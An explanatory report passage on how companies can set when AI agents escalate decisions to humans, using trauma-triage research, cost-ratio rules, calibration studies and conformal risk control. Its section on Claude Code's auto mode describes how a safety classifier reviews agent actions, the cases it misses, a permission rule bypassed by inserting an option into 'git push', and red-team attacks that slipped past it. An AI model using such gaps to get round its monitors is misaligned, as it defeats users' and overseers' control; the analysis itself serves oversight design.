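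The college's triage scheme used to have looser limits, allowing 5% to 10% under-triage and 30% to 50% over-triage, according to *Triage of the Trauma Patient* (Barraco, Chiu and colleagues, 2010), a guideline from an American association of trauma surgeons. Barraco and colleagues graded 88 studies on how to triage patients and found no randomised trials among them. They called the literature poor and noted that researchers had never agreed on what counts as a major injury.

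The American College of Surgeons tightened both limits in 2014, and hospitals could not have met both just by changing the threshold. The latest edition of its manual, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient (2026 Standards)* (2026), takes effect in October 2027.

Few trauma systems come close to the 5% limit on missed patients. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24.0%) arrived at hospital in 2023 without a trauma team to meet them. The Dutch limit is 10%, but *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system (one in which all of a region's hospitals take part) meets either limit with acceptable over-triage. A 5% limit requires a sensitivity of 95%, and none of the 22 checklists in the English comparison had a sensitivity above 72%.

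A fixed limit can also rule out a change that would be worth making. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* (Braken, Amsler and Gross, 2018) studied 1,378 patients treated by a Swiss hospital's trauma team. It simulated no longer calling the team solely because a patient had been in a car or truck that crashed at speed or was badly crushed. This change would have avoided 257 needless calls but missed another 8 severely injured patients, raising the share missed from 4.6% to 7.1%.

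A hospital bound by the 5% limit has to keep the item, however it weighs the two errors. Under the cost rule, it should keep the item only if having the team ready for one more severely injured patient is worth about 32 needless calls (257 / 8), which corresponds to a threshold of 3%. A hospital could reasonably decide either way.

### What it costs to find more patients

Economists have tried to price the two errors in trauma care. In *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) simulated the English trauma system with nine triage tools that balanced sensitivity and specificity differently. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in perfect health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on what is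 worth paying for, usually accepted treatments that cost up to £20,000 per QALY gained, and sometimes up to £30,000.

The table gives results per 100,000 patients, of whom 8,916 have severe injuries. It leaves out three tools because a mixture of two others would bring the same health gains at a lower cost. The last column compares each tool with the one in the row above.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Severe cases treated at a trauma centre | Others treated there | Cost per extra QALY |
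|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% / 88.6% | 4,607 | 13,841 | – |
| 57.0% / 80.0% | 6,331 | 21,339 | £25,039 |
| 64.2% / 76.1% | 6,763 | 24,741 | £27,311 |
| 87.5% / 62.8% | 8,165 | 36,334 | £27,624 |
| 90.4% / 58.4% | 8,339 | 40,177 | £35,791 |
| 99.8% / 2.5% | 8,904 | 88,906 | £77,477 |

If the health service will pay £20,000 per QALY, the best tool is one with a sensitivity of 28.4%, while at £30,000 it is a different one, with a sensitivity of 87.5%. Both are below the 95% that the American limit requires. Pollard and colleagues note that highly sensitive triage was also unlikely to be worth its cost in an earlier American model.

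The extra cost comes mainly from patients with lesser injuries. Raising sensitivity from 28.4% to 87.5% sends an additional 3,558 severely injured patients to trauma centres, along with 22,493 patients with lesser injuries, or about six for each severely injured patient. Raising it from 90.4% to 99.8% sends only 565 additional severely injured patients, along with 48,729 with lesser injuries, or about 86 for each.

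The best sensitivity changes so much between the two price limits because the three steps up to 87.5% all cost about the same per QALY, between £25,000 and £28,000. A small change in what the health service will pay can therefore change which sensitivity is best. For the same reason, the 28.4% and 87.5% tools differ little in average overall value, by less than £100 per patient at either limit once health gains are counted in pounds. But that average doesn't show the difference in deaths in hospital, which is about 130 per 100,000 patients.

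The results also depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Pollard and colleagues assumed that trauma centres benefit only patients with an injury score of 16 or more. When they gave patients with scores of 9 to 15 a quarter of that benefit, the best tool at £30,000 per QALY became the one that sends almost everyone to a trauma centre. When they fixed every input at its average instead of allowing for uncertainty, every step up in sensitivity cost more than £30,000 per QALY, so the least sensitive tool was best at both limits. They trusted the analysis that allowed for uncertainty.

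The model also makes a missed patient look less harmful than a missed case would be for many agents, because it assumes that about a third of the severely injured patients whom crews take to a local hospital later transfer to a trauma centre and get the full benefit of its care. As a result, more than half of severely injured patients reach a trauma centre even with the tool that has 28.4% sensitivity. Some of an agent's mistakes can also be corrected later. If it wrongly refuses a refund, for example, the customer can complain and a clerk can pay it. But if it sends money to a fraudster, the company may never recover it. A company should therefore allow for later correction when it estimates the cost of an error, and should not treat the English result as a reason to accept low sensitivity elsewhere.

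### When a fixed cap is better

A company could instead cap the share of serious cases that the agent misses, then choose the highest threshold that stays within the cap. This will sometimes cost more than following the cost-ratio rule. The extra cost is easiest to justify when errors do irreversible harm.

A thousand $100 errors add as much to expected cost as one $100,000 error. A large company may not care which it gets, but a customer who loses $100,000 may be ruined, and the money saved on reviews goes to somebody else. No payment reverses a death or the publication of somebody's medical records. A company could still use the cost-ratio rule by assigning such harms a very high price, but the threshold would then depend almost entirely on that price, which nobody can check.

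The company can still use the rule when it is unsure what an error will cost. If an error is equally likely to cost $100 or $1,000, the company should use the average, $550, which gives a threshold of 0.9% for a $5 review. The rule is harder to apply when the evidence doesn't support even a rough range.

Even after decades of research in trauma care, it is hard to estimate the cost of a miss from outcomes alone. *Right patient to the right place*, an evaluation of a six-year training programme for ambulance crews, found significantly higher mortality among severely injured patients who were under-triaged. But at the Swiss hospital, 8.8% of the severely injured patients who did not get the trauma team died, compared with 24.2% of those who did. A risk score had predicted almost the same mortality for both groups, about 22% to 23%. The patients without a team may have been more stable in ways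 that the score did not capture, so the comparison does not show that missing them was harmless.

Whoever estimates the cost of an agent's mistakes may also have a reason to choose a low figure. A company pays its reviewers, while customers or the public often bear much of the loss from mistakes. If the company counts only its own losses, the cost-ratio rule will give a threshold that is too high for everyone else. A cap agreed with a client or set by a regulator reduces this risk.

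Lost public trust is another cost that is easy to leave out. A few widely reported failures could lead customers to stop using an agent altogether, and the cost of any one error would not include that loss. A published cap also gives outsiders something definite to check. Under-triage fell from 32.7% to 6.3% over the six years of the training programme, close to the 5% target. This suggests that a target can help people improve, although the study was not designed to show that the programme caused the fall. But a target offers the public little assurance if almost nobody meets it, as in much of trauma care.

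Before adopting a cap, a company should calculate how much it would pay for each error prevented. In the running example, moving from the lower threshold to a 5% cap catches 15 more cases a day and adds 1,455 needless escalations. The 1,470 extra reviews would cost $7,350, or $490 for each error prevented. That is too much to prevent a $60 late fee, but it might be worth paying to prevent an action that could expose a patient's records.

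A cap is better than minimising expected cost when a reviewer could prevent the harm and the harm is either irreversible or falls on people who have no say in the threshold. It should cover only the decisions that carry such harm. Applying the same 5% cap to late fees as to medical records would use up reviewers' time on errors that are easy to correct.

Companies also need to consider volume, which matters more for agents than in trauma care because an agent's workload can double in a month. At 10,000 decisions a day, a 5% cap allows 15 misses a day, but at 20,000 it allows 30. To keep misses at 15 as the work doubles, the company has to raise sensitivity from 95% to 97.5%. For irreversible harm, it may be better to limit the number of misses than the rate.

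Some triggers are too weak to meet a strict cap without escalating almost everything. In the English model, the tool that identifies 99.8% of severely injured patients also sends 97.5% of the others to a trauma centre. If an agent's trigger performs like that on an irreversible action, the company gains little by letting the agent choose which cases to escalate. It would be simpler to require human approval for every such action until a better trigger is available.

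## Choosing what triggers an escalation

A company that has set a threshold needs a trigger to identify the cases above it. The four kinds of trigger miss different cases, so most agents need more than one.

| Trigger | What it reads | How it decides | What it tends to miss | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A few recorded facts, such as an amount | Any match escalates | Cases that nobody wrote a rule for | Run it over past cases |
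| Score with a cut-off | Many facts together | Escalates above a set probability | Kinds of case absent from its training data | Compare its scores with outcomes in new data |
| Agent's own judgement | Everything the agent has read | The agent stops and asks | Mistakes the agent makes confidently | Give it cases with known answers |
| Separate checker | The request and the proposed action | Allows or blocks each action | Harmful actions that look authorised | Run it on real and staged harmful actions |

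### How a panel wrote the English checklist

The "specific" checklist for English ambulance crews is a good model for writing fixed rules, because Fuller and colleagues recorded how they chose each item. They first collected all 97 criteria that English ambulance services already used for adults, and the experts they surveyed suggested 12 more. Many of the 109 were versions of the same sign with different cut-offs, so the researchers sorted them into 27 categories, such as chest injuries and falls.

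They then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and answer again. Of the 91 experts they invited, 54 completed the first round and 38 the third. A category went onto the list if at least 80% supported it and came off if fewer than half did. Nine categories passed, three for vital signs and six for injuries. No category based on how the accident happened reached 80%, and support for including people thrown from a vehicle fell from 76% to 61% between rounds.

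A panel of eleven clinicians turned the results into a checklist. Crews check its criteria in parallel, and meeting any one of them is enough to refer a patient. The panel departed from the survey in two places. It restored skull fractures to match the team's definition of major trauma, although 63% of respondents had voted to leave them out. It also added a final criterion, "significant clinical concern", so that a crew could refer a patient who met none of the others. The panel supported this criterion unanimously, although only 72% of the survey's respondents had supported something similar.

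In 2021 the panel revised the list after seeing how the criteria performed on real patients. It dropped the criterion for a missing pulse at the wrist, which added nothing to the one for low blood pressure. It also narrowed the chest injury criterion to patients who newly needed oxygen, which slightly improved specificity without reducing sensitivity.

This kind of pruning matters because, when any one criterion can trigger an escalation, adding another can only increase the number of cases caught and the number flagged needlessly. The West Midlands checklist has optional items for special circumstances. When Fuller and colleagues added these to the other steps, sensitivity rose from 53% to 86%, but specificity fell from 85% to 28%.

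A company can write an agent's rules in much the same way, starting from its existing approval limits and past incidents. It can then test each candidate rule on logged decisions. It also needs to record which rule triggered each escalation. *Adherence to national trauma triage criteria in Norway* (Hoås, Majeed and colleagues, 2024) found that 12 of 35 hospitals did not record which criterion had led them to call the trauma team. Those hospitals cannot easily tell which criteria cause most of their needless calls.

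The Ottawa ankle rules show how well a short checklist can work when its job is narrow. They tell a doctor to X-ray an injured ankle if the patient has pain or tenderness at certain points on the ankle bones or cannot put weight on the foot. *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 studies of 8,560 adults and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 25%. Earlier reviews had put sensitivity in adults at 97% to 99%. By the newer figures, if 100 of 1,000 patients had a fracture, the rules would miss 9 of them and spare 225 patients without a fracture an X-ray. Such low specificity is acceptable because an X-ray is quick and cheap, but it would be hard to accept if each needless referral took up a trauma team.

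### A checklist or a statistical model

Fuller and colleagues preferred a checklist to a statistical model, which combines many signs into one probability, because crews already know and value the checklist format and can use it easily in difficult conditions. They also noted that rules written by experts have worked well elsewhere in medicine, for example in assessing chest pain. They argued that statistical models are more complex, often need very large datasets, and can be hard to interpret and introduce. They expected machine learning in particular to do poorly because the available signs predict major trauma only weakly.

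Some of these objections have weakened. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Performance of the National Field Triage Guidelines Using Machine Learning*, had data on 672,309 patients to train a model. Gulickx, Lokerman and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model*, built a model for a Dutch triage app that uses 12 facts about the patient and still works if some are missing. They argue that checklists cannot account for how signs interact. For example, slightly low blood pressure and mild confusion might each fall short of a cut-off but be worrying together. The objections about ease of use hardly apply to an agent, because software can apply a complex model as easily as a checklist.

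The Dutch model identified more of the severely injured than the crews did, but it also produced many more false alarms. Gulickx and colleagues tested it on 29,737 patients from a region they had not used to train it. With the cut-off set for a specificity of 65%, it identified 85.2% of the severely injured. The crews in that region had identified 70.4%, with a specificity of 86.6%. The model would therefore have sent about 136 more severely injured patients to trauma centres, along with about 6,200 more people with lesser injuries, or roughly 46 for each extra severe case.

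The crews score about 2.7 and the model about 2.4 on the log-odds measure of discrimination that Mohan and colleagues applied to emergency doctors. The model finds more of the severely injured because its threshold is lower, and it does not seem to distinguish them from other patients any better than the crews did. The comparison is rough because the crews' choice of hospital also depended on distance. The model also relies on the crews' judgement, since half of its 12 inputs record whether the crews suspected a serious injury.

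A score may therefore be most useful when added to human judgement. When Dutch crews used an earlier version of the app, under-triage fell from 31.8% to 26.8%, while over-triage stayed at about 20%.

Scores suit frequent decisions whose outcomes soon become known, such as small refunds, because the company can collect enough errors to train and check a model. Fixed rules are better for rare and serious cases because a company can set them without first collecting hundreds of errors. For example, it can require approval for every change to a supplier's bank details.

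### What happens when people ignore the rules

A good rule works only if people follow it. *Noncompliance with American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma recommended criteria* (Tignanelli, Vander Kolk and colleagues) covers 51,792 patients at 29 Michigan trauma centres. The American College of Surgeons lists six criteria, any one of which should bring the full trauma team. The records covered four of them: very low blood pressure, a gunshot wound to the central body, deep unconsciousness and the need for emergency help with breathing. Only 66% of patients who met at least one of these four got the full team.

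Of the patients who met a criterion but were under-triaged, 30% died, compared with 21% of all other patients. That gap overstates the difference the full team makes, because the other patients include people with lesser injuries who never needed it. Among patients who met a criterion and got the full team, 26% died. Centres that followed the criteria more closely had lower mortality after adjustment for differences between patients, but Tignanelli and colleagues accept that these centres may simply have been better hospitals.

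There is still a good case for following these criteria. Perfect compliance would have brought the full team to another 728 severely injured patients and added 1,311 needless calls, fewer than two for each additional patient reached. But the 88% of under-triaged patients who met none of the four criteria would still not have had the full team. Only 4% of these patients died, but there were so many of them that they accounted for half of the deaths among under-triaged patients (216 of 433).

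English crews, by contrast, did better when they departed from their checklists, and Fuller and colleagues warn that pressing them to comply could backfire. The results may differ because one rule is right more often than the other. In the Michigan study, 63% of patients with very low blood pressure needed an emergency intervention, whereas Fuller and colleagues estimate that only 9% of patients flagged by the West Midlands checklist would have major trauma. The two studies measured different outcomes in different populations, but strict compliance makes more sense for a rule that is usually right.

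Software makes rules easier to follow. In a trial described in *Effectiveness of implementation strategies*, clinicians used the Ottawa ankle rules for 93% of patients when the electronic record showed a reminder, compared with 62% without one. With an agent, a company can go further and block an action until a human approves it.

Software rules can miss the actions they are meant to catch, however. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, a user can require approval for any command that begins with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository. Anthropic warns that this rule misses the command when an extra option appears between "git" and "push". A payment limit has the same weakness if it only looks for certain words in the agent's instructions. Putting the limit in the payment system is safer because every payment must pass through it.

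### The agent's own judgement

An agent has read the whole case, so it may notice problems that no rule or score covers, such as a customer's story that doesn't make sense. The clinical concern criterion in the English checklist serves a similar purpose.

Models differ in how readily they escalate when uncertain. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the implicit thresholds of two models in the same family, Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, were 25 percentage points apart. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold, so a company has to measure the threshold of the model it plans to use, and measure again when it switches models.

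*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly estimates an agent's chance of success as it works, and hands over the task once the expected loss from continuing exceeds the expected loss from handing over. Shaikh's agents hand over to other agents, but the same comparison applies when a human takes over. Shaikh proves that the method's extra loss, compared with having perfect estimates, depends on how well calibrated the estimates are. The main danger is a confidently wrong prediction, as when an agent misreads a death certificate without noticing and so has no reason to ask for help.

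An agent should therefore be able to escalate when it is unsure, even if no other trigger applies, but it should not be able to cancel an escalation because it is confident. This gives up a possible benefit, since English crews cut needless referrals largely by leaving out patients whom the checklist would have flagged. But the crews could examine those patients themselves, whereas an agent's confidence often rests on the same misread document that caused the error.

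### A separate checker: Claude Code's auto mode

A separate checker that judges the agent's actions avoids some of this problem. Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August and cited, among other evidence, an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

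Anthropic's documentation sets out the order in which Claude Code handles each action:

1. **Permission rules run first.** A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule puts it to the user and an "allow" rule usually lets it through. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. **Routine actions go ahead.** If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions such as protected locations.
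3. **The classifier checks nearly everything else.** If it fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.
4. **The agent gets the reason for any block.** It can then look for a safer way to do the task.
5. **Repeated blocks return control to the user.** After three in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user to decide. It resumes if the user approves the action.

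The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier allows other normally blocked actions if the user specifically asks for them. For example, the agent can overwrite a shared code history with a "force-push" if the user asked for exactly that, but not if the user only asked it to "clean up the repo".

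Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to upload anything. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code has removed the message to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always hold.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or most of the material the agent has retrieved. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this stops the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps hostile instructions in web pages away from it. But the classifier also has less information, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

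The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

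In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Better information about the action would not fix this, because the mistake concerned what the user meant.

Outside testers can look for other gaps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones that got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. It also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had not shared, which suggests that the improvement went beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

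A block in auto mode doesn't by itself escalate the decision to the user. A wrong block usually just means the agent has to try again, so the classifier can be cautious without using the user's time. Only blocks count toward the limits of three and twenty, so a harmful action that the classifier allows doesn't help trigger an escalation. If Claude Code reaches a limit while running without a user present, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

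### A trigger set for the example agent

Suppose the agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day handles refunds, supplier invoices and late fees. Its company could use these triggers, any one of which is enough to escalate a case:

- **Fixed rules.** A human must approve any refund over $500, the first payment after a supplier's bank details change, and any permanent deletion of records. A case also goes to a human if one of the automatic checks fails to return an answer.
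- **Checker.** A separate model compares each proposed action with the customer's request and the company's policy, without seeing the agent's explanation. Blocks go back to the agent, and the third block on the same case goes to a reviewer.
- **Score.** A case goes to a reviewer if its chance of error is above the cost-ratio threshold, which is 8.3% for a $60 late fee.
- **Agent's own doubt.** The agent can escalate any case that the other triggers would let through.

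The company also forbids the agent from sending customer records outside the company or changing its own limits. Reviewers cannot approve these actions through the agent.

No confidence score, checker or agent can override the fixed rules or these bans. An agent that is 99.9% sure a customer is owed $900 must still ask, because the $500 limit sets how much it has authority to pay. When a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details, the agent may be very confident because the false details are in the company's records. The payments staff would see the same records, so the rule should also require them to phone the supplier on a number the company held before the change.

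The misread death certificate is harder to catch. No fixed rule covers a refusal to waive a $60 fee, and the checker may find nothing wrong with the refusal. The score could catch the mistake if the company has a second program read each certificate and raises the estimated chance of error when the two readings differ. If both programs misread the certificate the same way, the mistake will probably get through.

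The company should judge each trigger by what it adds to the others. In the invented figures below, each row includes only the cases that the triggers above it did not escalate.

| Trigger | Cases needing a human | Needless escalations | Needless per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 110 | 150 | 1.4 |
| Checker | 60 | 120 | 2 |
| Score | 80 | 560 | 7 |
| Agent's own doubt | 20 | 140 | 7 |
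| Total | 270 | 970 | 3.6 |

Together the triggers catch 90% of the 300 cases that need a human, with a specificity of 90%. If an error costs $100, it is worth accepting up to 19 needless reviews to catch one more of these cases, so every trigger is worth keeping. If an error costs only $30, the limit is 5, and the company should raise the score's cut-off and tell the agent to ask only when it has stronger doubts. It should keep the fixed rules as they are, because they cover irreversible actions and decisions the agent has no authority to make.

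## Testing and correcting the agent's own judgement of when to ask

An agent may keep a case it should have escalated because it overestimates its accuracy, or because it gives too little weight to the cost of a mistake. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of error is above 5%. Suppose one agent is wrong on 12% of a group of cases but estimates 3%, so it acts. A second agent has the same error rate and estimates it correctly, but acts anyway. Their logs look the same, but the first agent needs better estimates and the second needs a lower threshold for escalating.

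### Measuring calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, a company can group decisions with known answers by the agent's confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share the agent got right. If the agent was right on 80% of the decisions it made with 95% confidence, it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group.

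An agent's confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still not help it choose which cases to escalate. Suppose two agents each get 900 of 1,000 decisions right. Agent A reports 90% confidence every time. Agent B reports 99% on 800 decisions, of which 792 are right, and 54% on the other 200, of which 108 are right. Both have a calibration error of zero. But if they escalate whenever the chance of error is above 5%, agent A escalates everything, while agent B escalates 200 decisions and catches 92 of its 100 errors. If a review costs $5 and a missed error costs $100, the total cost is $5,000 for agent A and $1,800 for agent B.

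The Brier score does distinguish the two agents. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, so agent B, at 0.058, does better than agent A, at 0.090. Shaikh recommends using the calibration error as an alarm and the Brier score as the measure to improve.

Shaikh also proves that, at the break-even threshold, bad estimates raise the cost per decision by at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between the estimated and true chances of success. If an error costs $100 and the estimates are off by three percentage points on average, the increase is at most $3 per decision. The actual increase is often much lower, because most small misjudgements don't move a case across the threshold.

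### Eight models and their thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated the two faults by telling models how accurate their predictions were likely to be. They used records of people's decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. As a further check, they used survey answers about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. They tested eight models from four families, usually on 250 cases per condition.

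Each test had two turns, as in the loan example. In the first, the model predicted the human's decision and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act or escalate. Because the statistic in the prompt gave the accuracy, differences between models in the second turn mostly reflect how they weighed the two errors.

The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy and found where the line crossed 50%. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio that would justify that crossing point.

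| Model | Accuracy at which it is as likely to act as to escalate | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so no cost ratio would justify it. The other thresholds are not mistakes in themselves, because the prompt included no costs at this stage.

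DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the accuracy statistic and recording how often the model escalated. If a model escalates 30% of cases both when given an accuracy figure of 90% and when given no figure, they infer that it estimates its own accuracy at 90%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

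An agent's estimates of its own accuracy can be close to correct on average but far off for particular kinds of cases. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but they were 38 percentage points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. An agent that handles refunds, invoices and late fees therefore needs its estimates checked separately for each.

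The self-estimates are indirect, since they depend on a model responding to its own belief as it does to a figure in the prompt. Some models also escalated more at certain higher accuracies than at lower ones, so a straight line only roughly describes their behaviour. The differences between models are too large for these problems to explain them all, but a company should not treat thresholds of 81% and 85% as meaningfully different.

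### What prompts and training can correct

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how bad each error is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% accuracy the right threshold. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model then chose correctly between answering and escalating, given that ratio.

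| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved when it was given only more reasoning or only the stated costs. With more reasoning, its predictions became more accurate, but it also escalated less and so acted too often. With both changes, it could use the costs in its reasoning. GPT-5-mini improved with each change, possibly because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning. Even with both, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

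The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model made the right choice 100% of the time in almost every test, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data. Its lowest score was 98.3%, on hotel bookings with the costs given in dollars.

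When the researchers removed the accuracy statistic, the model's score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

An invented accuracy figure does little harm when the cost ratio is extreme. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, so a model that assumes 80% accuracy escalates, which is nearly always right. If an error costs twice as much, the threshold is 50% and the model acts, which is usually right. But at a ratio of four, the threshold is 75%, close to the invented figures. A model that assumes 80% accuracy calculates an expected error cost of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, below the review cost of 1, and acts. If its true accuracy is 65%, the expected cost is 4 × 0.35 = 1.4, and it should have escalated. At this ratio, the model made the right choice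 only 48% to 68% of the time.

Fine-tuning therefore corrected how the model weighed the costs but not how it estimated its own accuracy. The weighing of costs is also easier to fix, because a company with a reliable accuracy figure for each kind of case can compare it with the threshold in ordinary code, without training a model. Producing that figure from past decisions is harder.

### Choosing a cut-off that limits the miss rate

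A company can limit missed cases even if the agent's confidence is poorly calibrated, as long as it has a score that tends to be higher for cases that need a human and a set of past cases that reviewers have labelled. The better the score separates cases that need a human from those that don't, the fewer needless escalations there will be under the same limit.

Suppose the company has 300 past cases that needed a human and wants to miss no more than 5% of such cases. It sorts the 300 by score, sets the cut-off at the 15th lowest score, and escalates everything at or above it. If a new case that needs a human comes from the same mix, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 301 positions below, between or above the past scores. Fourteen past cases score below the cut-off, which makes 15 positions there, so the chance of missing the new case is 15/301, or just under 5%.

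This method is a form of conformal risk control. With n labelled cases and a limit of α, the number of labelled cases that may fall below the cut-off is

allowed misses = ⌊(n + 1) × α⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses the rule to limit wrong answers from a language model. With 300 test problems and a 6.5% limit, at most 18 wrong answers may pass.

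The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of labelled cases, but a company with only one set could be unlucky. In this example, there is a 46% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. An exact binomial calculation gives stronger assurance. If the company lowers the cut-off until only 8 of the 300 fall below it, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is 3.4%. With 9 below, the chance is 6.5%, so a company that wants 95% confidence can allow no more than 8.

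Supporting a 5% limit on misses with 95% confidence requires at least 59 cases that need a human, with none missed. If only 3% of decisions need a human, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 random decisions to find 59 such cases, and about 10,000 to find 300. They cannot use only past escalations instead, because the old trigger already caught those cases.

Testing several cut-offs can also require more data, because one of them may pass by luck. In an example from *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, a company testing ten cut-offs needs at least 44 submitted answers with no errors to show with 90% confidence that the error rate among the answers a model submits is below 10%. For a single cut-off, 22 would be enough.

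The limit has to apply to the cases that need a human, not to all cases together. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared the two approaches on 15 datasets, including card fraud and truck failures. It found that a method could meet an overall target even when its possible answers included the correct one for under 1% of the rare cases. Setting a separate cut-off for each class raised that share by 61.7 percentage points on average.

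Some limits require many escalations even from a perfect trigger. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a minimum for a limit on errors among the decisions a system keeps. If the system is wrong on a share μ of all cases and the limit is α, it must pass on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. An agent that is wrong on 200 of 1,000 cases and has a 5% limit must escalate at least 158, even if it escalates nothing but errors. A real trigger also escalates correct decisions, so it will need more.

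All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Suppose the cut-off misses 14 of 300 cases that need a human (4.7%), and a new kind of fraud then grows to 10% of such cases. If the score misses all of it, the overall miss rate rises to about 14% (0.9 × 4.7% + 10%). The calculation still shows a 5% limit because it uses the old cases. A new product or a new version of the model can have the same effect, so the company needs to label new cases after any such change.

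Long tasks cause another problem, because one mistake often leads to the next. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit harmful actions by an agent that operates a phone, and notes that guarantees are harder to obtain when later steps depend on earlier ones. A company can avoid part of the problem by counting a whole task as one case, but the agent still has to decide when to stop within the task.

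### Updating confidence during a long task

Shaikh's method starts with the agent's usual success rate and updates it at each step, using a signal such as how uncertain the model is about its next word. The update is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds of success = old odds × (frequency of the signal in successful runs / frequency in failed runs)

An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks starts with odds of success of 1.5 (60 to 40). If it then produces a signal that is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75, which is a 43% chance of success. A second such signal lowers the chance to 27%. Past runs with known results show how common each signal is in failed and successful runs. The calculation treats each signal as separate evidence, so if the signals overlap, it counts some evidence twice and the estimate is too extreme.

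A simple rule hands a task to a human whenever that looks less costly than letting the agent finish it. In a simulation, this rule handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the very first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were right. But waiting can be useful, because the next step may show whether the agent is on the right track. A rule that takes this into account, found by working backwards from the last step, handed over only 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right at a lower cost.

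Waiting made sense in the simulation because an extra step took only a little computing time. In Shaikh's model, the agent should hand over at once if taking one more step would be worse than handing over, including the chance that the helper gets it wrong. An agent should therefore ask before an irreversible action, such as cancelling a flight, even if the action would have told it more about the task.

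Choosing the time well doesn't help if a failing run looks like a successful one. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing runs signals typical of success, accuracy in the simulation fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%. A company that watched only the escalation rate might conclude that its agent had improved.

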